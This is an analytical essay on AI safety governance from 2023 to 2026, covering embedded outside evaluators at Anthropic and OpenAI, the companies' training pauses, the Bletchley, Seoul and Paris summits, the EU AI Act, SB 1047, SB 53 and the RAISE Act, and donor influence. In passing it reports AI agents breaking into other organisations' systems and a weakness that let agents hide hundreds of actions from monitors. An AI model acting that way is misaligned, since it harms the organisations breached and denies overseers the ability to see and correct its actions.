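### Outside evaluators, promised and delivered

The promise to embed evaluators is easier to check than the promise to go slower, because outsiders can compare the access they get with what the companies said in September.

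Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody who does significant other business with a laboratory should be its embedded evaluator.

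Anthropic then gave METR access on much better terms. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. This is a substantial change, because METR's chief executive had once complained that confidentiality agreements kept its staff from raising the alarm, but the arrangement depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

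OpenAI has delivered less. In October it dismissed three safety employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November the company signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the terms didn't meet Altman's pledge.

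The details support him. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first project lasts six weeks. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than METR had proposed. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. But Apollo's terms don't let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and OpenAI has called the agreements a first phase.

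Even limited access has let outside evaluators find weaknesses in a company's systems. In October METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If the fixes are real, the review led OpenAI to make specific changes, though its staff might have found the same weaknesses later.

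More access won't solve the scientific problem that Barnett and Thiergart described. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very hard to learn from a test how a model would behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who studies evaluation, thought test results were becoming less accurate as researchers moved from testing single models to groups of agents.

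### Why the companies slowed down

The incidents are the most obvious explanation, and the evidence supports it. OpenAI stopped work immediately after the break-in, and its new safeguards addressed that kind of failure by isolating research systems from the internet and from each other. Amodei named the incident as one of his two reasons. He also wrote that a pause had made "little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. The pause letter evidently hadn't persuaded him. He changed his mind because of what the models had since become able to do, and what they had done.

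An incident alone doesn't determine how a company responds. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI could likewise have treated its incident as an ordinary security fault, fixed it and carried on training. But its framework defined a critical level of hacking ability, and OpenAI cited the chance that Astra had reached this level as a separate reason for going slower. Such frameworks came partly from METR's earlier work, so outsiders probably had some influence on where OpenAI set that level.

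The METR and Redwood investigation can't explain OpenAI's first pauses, because the report came out eight days after the August announcement. The investigation may well have influenced Amodei, who linked to METR's report when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" and gave METR as his example of an embedded evaluator. Without METR, he might still have called for a slowdown, but he would have had fewer credible evaluators to propose.

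The Stanford Review makes a hostile version of the claim that people trained by the movement were responsible, alleging a premeditated effort by effective altruists to use the incident to win support for a slowdown. It traces the careers and funding of the investigators at METR and Redwood, and of the two nonprofits that helped organise a July letter from employees of the frontier developers. Many of the ties are real, and several of the investigators had worked at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute, 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving. But shared employers and donors don't prove a plan, and people who had spent a decade worrying about AI agents would have reacted to this incident without being told to. The newspaper also makes mistakes, such as naming Jaan Tallinn as the current head of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs.

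Apart from the conspiracy, the article describes roughly what the movement's defenders claim as a success. When the crisis came, people trained in the field were already working at the testers, the campaign groups and the companies. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy before he founded Anthropic. Researchers' objections also helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, which is evidence that safety staff can have influence, though nobody has shown that any institute trained those researchers. They were in a much stronger position than the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed, perhaps because their company had just had a very public failure.

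Legal risk probably mattered too. OpenAI's agents had entered other organisations' systems, and the company told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating the industry. Fear of lawsuits would explain the notifications, the stronger isolation and the tight terms OpenAI set for its evaluators. It is a poor explanation for Anthropic's agreement with METR, since few lawyers would advise a company to let outsiders publish its mistakes. No public record shows what the companies' lawyers advised.

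The remaining possible explanation is commercial advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race would help preserve its lead, and a reputation for caution might attract customers and investors. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, and announced its training delay 11 days later.

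Commercial advantage explains the call to slow down together better than it explains the delay itself, because a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Yet the delay is what one would expect under Anthropic's revised policy. Williams and Freund read the policy as saying that the company will go beyond its basic safeguards if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. In November 2026 Anthropic had a strong position and a lot of new money, and its main rival had also recently paused. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. If he does so while OpenAI is catching up, commercial advantage will be a much weaker explanation.

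## What changed in law and government, and who caused it

Anthropic's training delay is voluntary, so the company can end it at any time. A law is harder to drop and can make every competitor take the same precautions. Since 2023 governments have held summits, set up institutes to test AI models and passed a few laws. How much credit or blame the field deserves depends on who proposed each measure and how much of it survived.

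### How Rishi Sunak came to worry about extinction

Britain is the best-documented case. In spring 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, mainly wanted AI to help the economy grow. His government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose first aim, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, was to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in AI. A TIME profile reported that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design the taskforce. By November it had become the world's first government AI institute, and its job was to test models for dangerous abilities.

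Much of the change seems to have followed a meeting Rishi Sunak held at Downing Street in May 2023 with Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The fullest account, TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), relies on two people with knowledge of the meeting. After discussing the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks of AI and why they had signed a declaration comparing it to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit Britain was planning, and each agreed to let British officials test new models before release.

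The declaration came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with a $5.2 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The witnesses' account therefore looks like direct evidence that the field's work reached the prime minister, although the dates don't quite fit. The center published the declaration on 30 May, but TIME puts the meeting about three weeks before Sunak's speech on 12 June, or around 22 May. Sunak may have seen the text early, or the witnesses may have remembered two events as one.

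It's also unclear who suggested the summit. TIME reports that Sunak invited the executives to it, but according to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the executives argued that Britain could lead one. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already proposed a global AI summit in London, though to discuss ethics rather than the risk of extinction.

In June Sunak announced the summit and put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth had signed the pause letter and had written, "We are not powerless to slow down this race." In July the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that Jaan Tallinn's fund largely paid for, presented Sunak's advisers with a paper on regulating frontier models. Staff from think tanks, universities and AI companies had helped write it.

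Leicht calls Sunak perhaps the most notable success of this kind of persuasion. He argues that in 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it. Safety advocates could therefore include their warnings in briefings that the politicians already wanted.

The field's ideas and people explain why Sunak chose a summit on the most extreme risks, and why a taskforce meant to build up British AI began to test other people's models. ChatGPT would probably have led Britain to do something about AI anyway, and Sunak was looking for a way to lead the world in technology, but neither explains those two choices. Some of the field's ideas reached Sunak through the chief executives, however, so he learned about the danger partly from the companies he might have regulated. Haydn Belfield, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was modest about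 his side's role, saying that such groups had petitioned the government for years and he wasn't sure they had become any better at it.

### What Bletchley and the institute achieved

The Bletchley summit produced agreements but no legal duties. China and the United States both signed a declaration that named the risks of frontier AI, and the governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Some governments and companies agreed to collaborate on testing. Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* that Sunak said the agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity". Gill made a smaller claim in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, that Sunak had attracted important guests and avoided a row over inviting China.

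The institute was the more substantial result. Its £100 million in funding was about ten times the budget of the American institute, which the US commerce secretary announced at the same summit. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models that the public couldn't yet use. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that he would have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but that this one moved as quickly as a start-up.

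Its early negotiations showed how little power it had. British officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they could examine the models more deeply. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. The officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake, because they needed the companies' goodwill to test anything. The companies did make one useful concession, agreeing not to log the tests so that officials could run them unobserved.

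TIME concluded that the institute had yet to prove it could make AI safer, because it often didn't publish its results or reveal whether a company had acted on them. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, has pointed out that the institute also can't impose decisions on companies.

Only Parliament could give it that power. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It won the election, but the government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no such bill. The Centre for the Governance of AI suggests that ministers feared losing foreign investment. The advice they received may also have changed. Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but he presented AI to Labour's cabinet as a solution, according to the New Statesman (2026).

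Sunak opposes regulation. He told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" because the companies were cooperating with the testers in London. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that a few months earlier he had sought official clearance for a paid job as a senior adviser to Anthropic. His view predates the job, since he had already said in 2023 that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The field persuaded him more fully than any other politician, but he never wanted the laws that many in the field now think necessary.

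### Seoul and the promise with a deadline

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the third. They agreed to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

The governments that met in Seoul drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, so the promise made there goes back to work by Christiano and ARC Evals.

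The deadline probably had some effect. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford welcomed the new commitments that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI released shortly before the third summit. But the French company Mistral had published nothing, and hardly anyone seemed to care. Wildeford concluded that voluntary commitments work only if people shame the companies that break them. The promise not to develop a dangerous model has fared worse than the promise to publish, because several of the largest developers have since weakened their pledges to pause.

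### The Paris summit

Critics of the safety movement most often point to the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025. France renamed it the AI Action Summit and used it to raise money. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment, and banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The organisers moved discussion of the International AI Safety Report to a back room. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

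Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk who signed the pause letter, discussed this failure in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. People in his field had wrongly assumed that a new host might change the priorities but would still respect the process started at Bletchley. He admitted that he and many others had underestimated how fast politics was changing. Governments, he wrote, now wanted to win a race and had lost interest in significant regulation.

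In another commentary, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet added that the organisers had left the companies' safety frameworks out of the Paris summit's official programme. Companies had promised the frameworks in time for the summit, so governments lost that chance to ask about them.

The technology writer Azeem Azhar said that a ten-year run had ended, which would date its start to about the time of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) welcomed the end of the movement's influence and called existential risk a distraction from real dangers such as disinformation, cyberattacks and help for amateurs who want to build biological weapons. But MacCarthy praised the British and American institutes, one of the movement's main achievements, for testing for such dangers, and wanted governments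 to keep them.

Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth insisted that it had focused on security from the start. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sunak had also asked the institute to study social harms, and that the institute had invited grant applications on bias. Its work on extreme risks therefore survived the change better than its work on the ethics stream's concerns.

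Leicht thinks the movement's methods had stopped working before Paris. By 2025, politicians believed they understood AI, so they no longer needed experts to introduce them to it. They could also look up which side each expert had taken in earlier fights. Safety had become associated with the Biden administration, although few Democrats defended it.

The Paris summit is good evidence that attention and vocabulary can disappear quickly, but weaker evidence that the work had failed, because the British institute and the EU's new rules outlasted it. Wildeford predicted at the time that opinion would change again, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought a serious incident might change it. Governments took up the subject again after the Hugging Face break-in in 2026. Relying on such incidents for attention leaves the movement in a weak position, but it already had institutions in place when this one happened.

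### Biden's executive order

In October 2023, just before Bletchley, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained models more powerful than any that existed at the time, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order also covered discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers.

Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has long advised the US government, helped to draft the reporting rules, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. The Senate Commerce Committee claimed, in a hostile letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that the executive order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress.

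Together, these facts make a good case that RAND influenced Biden's order. Other groups might have made the same recommendations, but RAND also took part in the drafting. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further gift of $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy in the month Biden signed the order, which was too late to explain its contents.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so the reporting rules lasted less than 15 months. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly because neither step needs a vote in Congress. Trump's administration kept the American testing institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

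### The European rules

The EU has the strongest rules for frontier developers. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so much of the burden of complying would have fallen on the businesses that built products with it. The Future of Life Institute began lobbying to close this gap that year, before ChatGPT was released.

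In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose systems to the draft AI Act. Late that year France, Germany and Italy tried to replace such duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect their own companies. They failed, and the negotiators settled on a stricter set for models with "systemic risk". They initially defined these as models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level that only a handful then passed. The Act came into force in August 2024.

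Developers of such models have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to comply. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was vice-chair of another.

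The field seems to have influenced these rules. Its members worked on the text, and the rules single out models by the computing power used to train them, as Biden's order did with a threshold ten times higher. Researchers in the field had argued for this approach because it lets a government regulate a few very large companies and leave the rest alone. But computing power is easy to measure, so officials might have thought of using it themselves. The EU was going to pass an AI law anyway, but the field probably affected whether that law applied to the developers of the most powerful models or mainly to their customers.

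### From SB 1047 to SB 315

The field's influence on law is documented most extensively in the American states. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which means proposing it and helping a legislator to write and promote it. SB 1047's three sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth campaign group Encode. Their sponsorship is direct evidence of the field's influence on the bill.

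The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as an attack that killed many people or caused $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to get an independent audit every year. An early version created a new state agency to oversee these developers. Wiener removed the agency in August 2024 and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had happened, mostly to meet objections from Anthropic.

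OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress. Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford HAI, also opposed it because she thought it would hurt universities and developers who share their models freely. Bengio, Russell and Musk supported it, and Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered large, expensive models even if nobody used them for anything risky, while smaller models might be just as dangerous.

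Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of what California should do instead. They recommended openness about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener used their report to write SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Encode sponsored this bill too, and Anthropic endorsed it.

New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

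| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
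| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training | $1 million | $1 million |

The clauses about publishing and reporting survived, but those that could have stopped a release were dropped. This fits Karnofsky's experience that politicians find it easiest to require what companies already do. But SB 53 does require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company can now break the law by ignoring its own policy. It can still rewrite the policy, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons, and the fines are tiny for companies of this size.

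Legislators dropped yearly audits from drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Illinois's SB 315 brings them back. Audits matter more than most of the other dropped clauses, because without them a state has to rely largely on what a company reports about itself. Their return also shows that a proposal defeated in one state can come back in another, something one would miss by looking only at Newsom's veto.

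In early 2025 Leicht advised safety campaigners to stay out of another fight like the one over SB 1047. He thought state laws would do little about powerful AI, and that opponents would blame the campaigners for every unpopular rule. SB 53 avoided some of this because its main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so it can't easily ruin a start-up. Leicht was right to expect a reaction. An attempt in Congress to block state AI laws failed in the Senate by 99 votes to 1, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and the industry began to spend heavily on elections.

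### The White House accord

By mid-September 2026 Trump had dismissed calls for AI guardrails, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised to set up internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

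The break-in at Hugging Face and the alarm that followed are the most likely reasons he changed his mind. But the break-in doesn't explain why the accord mentions outside auditors. Testers such as METR and Apollo had argued for outside checks for years, SB 1047 would have required them, and Amodei had called for embedded evaluators 17 days earlier. An administration that had rejected the language of AI safety therefore endorsed one of the field's main proposals, though in its weakest form.

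Congress has considered stronger measures. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would make developers submit such systems to a federal testing programme before releasing them. The bill had not become law when the companies signed the accord.

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, which might help such a bill. But the AI Now Institute notes that Altman once told Congress regulation was "essential" and was lobbying against a minor safety provision 15 months later. A company may also support a weak national law because it would replace stricter state ones.

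### Did the think tanks achieve only weak rules?

More than a decade of work has produced few binding rules. Britain has no law on frontier models, Biden's executive order on AI has been revoked, and the American state laws mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. The field's strongest proposals, such as licences and bans on dangerous releases, failed nearly everywhere.

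The EU's rules are the main exception, since they require companies to reduce risks, and companies that don't can be fined heavily. The rules have been enforceable only since August 2026, so it's too early to know whether the Commission will use its powers against a major American company.

SB 53 is a weak law, but California would probably not have it without the people who proposed SB 1047, because Newsom commissioned the report behind SB 53 when he vetoed the earlier bill. Weak rules can also lead to stronger ones, since a state that already receives safety plans and incident reports can more easily notice when a company breaks its promises and justify a tougher law. But that depends on future legislators, and so far bills have usually become weaker before reaching a governor.

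### Did donors buy too much influence?

Other critics have nearly the opposite complaint, that a small network with rich donors gained far too much power over policy. The most detailed version is Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It describes the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy in effect created in 2022 with nearly $3 million. Horizon paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fellow in Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI.

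American law allows this, and other organisations pay for fellows too. Tim Stretton, who worked on congressional oversight at a watchdog group, still called it a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and the fellows could help write laws that affected both. Horizon replied that it didn't choose fellows for their views on AI risk or send them to particular offices. But a document from August 2022 invited candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued a range of opinions.

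Sunak's taskforce in Britain drew similar complaints. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, described it as "riddled with conflicts of interest". Byline Times (2023) pointed out that Christiano belonged to the taskforce while it was working with his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center. This overlap would have been a reason for strict rules about who could award work to whom. It isn't evidence that he gave bad advice, and few people outside the network knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

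Critics fear that such a network will serve the AI companies. Deborah Raji told Politico that licences would protect the largest firms, because only they could afford to comply. Open Philanthropy's spokesman answered that rules for frontier models put costs on the companies with the most money and spare smaller rivals. Either could happen, depending on how legislators write the rule. But SB 1047 counts against the claim that the network works for the industry, since organisations in the network sponsored the bill and OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought it. Jack Clark of Anthropic had also spoken against licences.

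In September 2026 the newsletter Dossier accused Amodei and his allies of trying to create an AI cartel, with evaluators from their own circle as gatekeepers. The newsletter offers no evidence that they agreed to keep competitors out. Its worry about evaluators is more reasonable, because a law requiring audits would give money and authority to a small group of people who know one another.

The AI Now Institute shares Ahmed's complaint that the network crowded out other concerns, and the European group AlgorithmWatch made a related case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The record is mixed. The Bletchley summit concentrated on extreme risks, but Biden's order also dealt with discrimination and workers' rights, as does the EU's Act. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 at the earliest,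 while its rules for the most powerful models went ahead. That looks like the crowding out the critics describe, although businesses had their own reasons to ask for a delay.

The two complaints are compatible because the network had access to elected politicians, but they could still overrule it and often did. Trump cancelled Biden's order, which officials had drafted with people from the network present, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047, much of which the network had written.

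In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep the document and its authorship off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan wasn't final. Even so, the public had no way to know that this advice came from a think tank with millions of dollars from one interested donor.

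Fuller disclosure would answer part of the complaint. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, told the Washington Examiner for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules". That may be true, but the rules allow private donors to pay for people who work on laws the donors care about. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, has said governments should ideally employ enough experts of their own to make programmes like his unnecessary.

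## Whether public pressure does more than research and expert advice

The AI safety movement's experts helped write SB 1047, but they couldn't stop Newsom from vetoing it. For years the movement had mostly followed an inside strategy, seeking change through expert advice and jobs in companies or government. Some critics who share its aims think this was the wrong method and would have preferred an outside strategy of public campaigns and elections. They argue that donors paid for too much research and too little advocacy, that experts lost their standing as neutral advisers once AI became a partisan issue, and that elected officials respond to voters.

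### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a small lobbying group in Washington that talked openly about the risk of catastrophe. It wanted Congress to require licences and independent audits for advanced AI. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to strengthen draft bills, for example by giving a safety office more powers. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

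Its former staff blame themselves as well as the donors. One admits that the group hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members early. But they estimate that American AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate, and that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. More than ten fellowships train researchers, but none trains advocates. The group's former executive director found about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate among the people who decide on grants, and suspects that these people fund the kind of work they know. He says the donors never told him what results they expected.

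He also estimates that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A long report won't reach that staffer unless someone turns it into a draft bill and explains it in person. He thinks the movement already has a dozen good ideas that nobody is turning into law, so continuing to pay for more makes little sense.

The ratio alone doesn't settle much, because the right balance depends on what one more advocate would achieve compared with one more researcher. The estimates also come from people whose group had just closed for lack of such funding, and one of them admits that nobody knows what effect it had. Donors had some reasons for caution. Clumsy lobbying can start a partisan fight or help pass a flawed law, and either does more harm than an unread report. American tax rules also discourage gifts to lobbying groups. Several people who knew the donors told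 the former employee that the group's own shortcomings had put them off, mainly, rather than a general dislike of advocacy.

### Experts who had taken sides

Leicht argues that safety proposals needed another source of support once politicians could look up which side an expert had taken over SB 1047. A proposal can still become law if voters care about it a great deal, if a party adopts it, or if it requires so little political capital that both parties can pass it quietly. In early 2025 he thought AI safety had none of these advantages. He partly blames a decision, inherited from effective altruism, to persuade elites and make little effort to reach the public.

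One of Leicht's readers pointed out that nuclear scientists had the same problem. In the debate over the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, some scientists used their expertise to argue for a ban, while others who were equally qualified questioned whether it would work. The dispute damaged the public image of scientists as objective experts. The Senate still approved the treaty, which suggests that experts can win the policy they argue for even after losing some of their reputation for objectivity.

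Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also criticises the movement's narrow base. Members explained themselves in long blog posts and private meetings, partly because they feared publicity would start a race to build the technology. One campaigner says that, as a result, most people respond to them with "Who are you guys?" In Transformer's view, industry lobbyists and populist politicians filled the space the movement left.

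A mass movement would not necessarily do better, and Leicht himself opposes one. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes his prediction that such a movement would "muddy the policy conversation through untractable or misguided proposals". Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a report on AI protest for the research group Social Change Lab, replied that many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects.

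### From the pause letter to the protests

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 was an early test of outside pressure. The institute asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly agree. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium.

The letter's failure is only weak evidence that public pressure doesn't work, because the letter applied so little of it. The signatories couldn't fine a company, leave it without engineers or vote its supporters out of office. Most of the attention went to prominent signatories such as Bengio and Musk, so the letter was closer to public expert advice than to a popular campaign.

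Protesters later tried to build such a campaign with demonstrations and hunger strikes, but few people joined them. In March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. The publication Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly white men. Protesters like these asked chief executives to promise to pause AI development if everyone else did, and that condition made the demand hard to turn into a slogan.

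In June Anthropic took a position fairly close to this, saying it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. But its stated reason was that AI might soon be able to improve itself without much human help, and nothing suggests that a small street protest had changed the company's mind.

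The protests also made the movement easier to associate with violence. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction from AI and, according to Transformer, had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack, and one suspect's behaviour is very weak evidence about the other campaigners. But Leicht had already warned that a popular campaign would associate reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

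### A book and an employees' letter

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, came out in September 2025. It argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore stop companies from building one. Yudkowsky had been making this argument for years, but the book presented it to the general public.

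The book seems to have changed at least one politician's mind. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that it persuaded Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the progressive caucus in Congress, to take the risk of extinction seriously. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but a year later he found it much easier to meet them. In September 2026, a meeting with one representative grew to about six, who asked questions such as "How much time do we have?" The book may explain why they went to Soares, but it doesn't explain the timing, because they came after the break-in at Hugging Face and a widely reported resignation.

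In July 2026 employees of the frontier developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later Amodei called for a slowdown under nearly the same title, so he may well have had the letter in mind. But he gave the break-in at Hugging Face as his reason, and borrowing the title wouldn't mean that the letter had persuaded him.

Employees can pressure a company in a way that protesters can't, because the company needs their work. In a better documented example from the same summer, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a planned $25 million donation to a group that opposes strict AI regulation, amid heavy criticism from the company's staff, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The criticism seems to have affected how an executive spent his money, though not how the company trained its models.

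### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced online that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pre-training there and at OpenAI for three years, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, and three American television networks interviewed him.

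Coxon revealed no misconduct and said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that competition would push companies to cut corners. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, although he still owned some in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing for the company.

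Earlier resignations like Coxon's had attracted far less attention. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". The main difference seems to be that Coxon resigned after a summer of news about AI agents escaping control. If so, campaigners can't easily create such a moment, though they can prepare for one.

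Within days of Coxon's resignation, the heads of rival companies agreed that it was time to slow down. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* presents this as part of the response to him, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The timing is consistent with that, but Anthropic had been talking about a pause since June, and Amodei's essay gave other reasons. Coxon may have affected when Amodei spoke and how many people listened. No law followed quickly, partly because the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess.

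### What people support and what they care about

Pollsters can measure whether people support a policy, or how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues, which is called salience. A politician can safely ignore a policy that 80% of people support if hardly any of them will base their vote on it.

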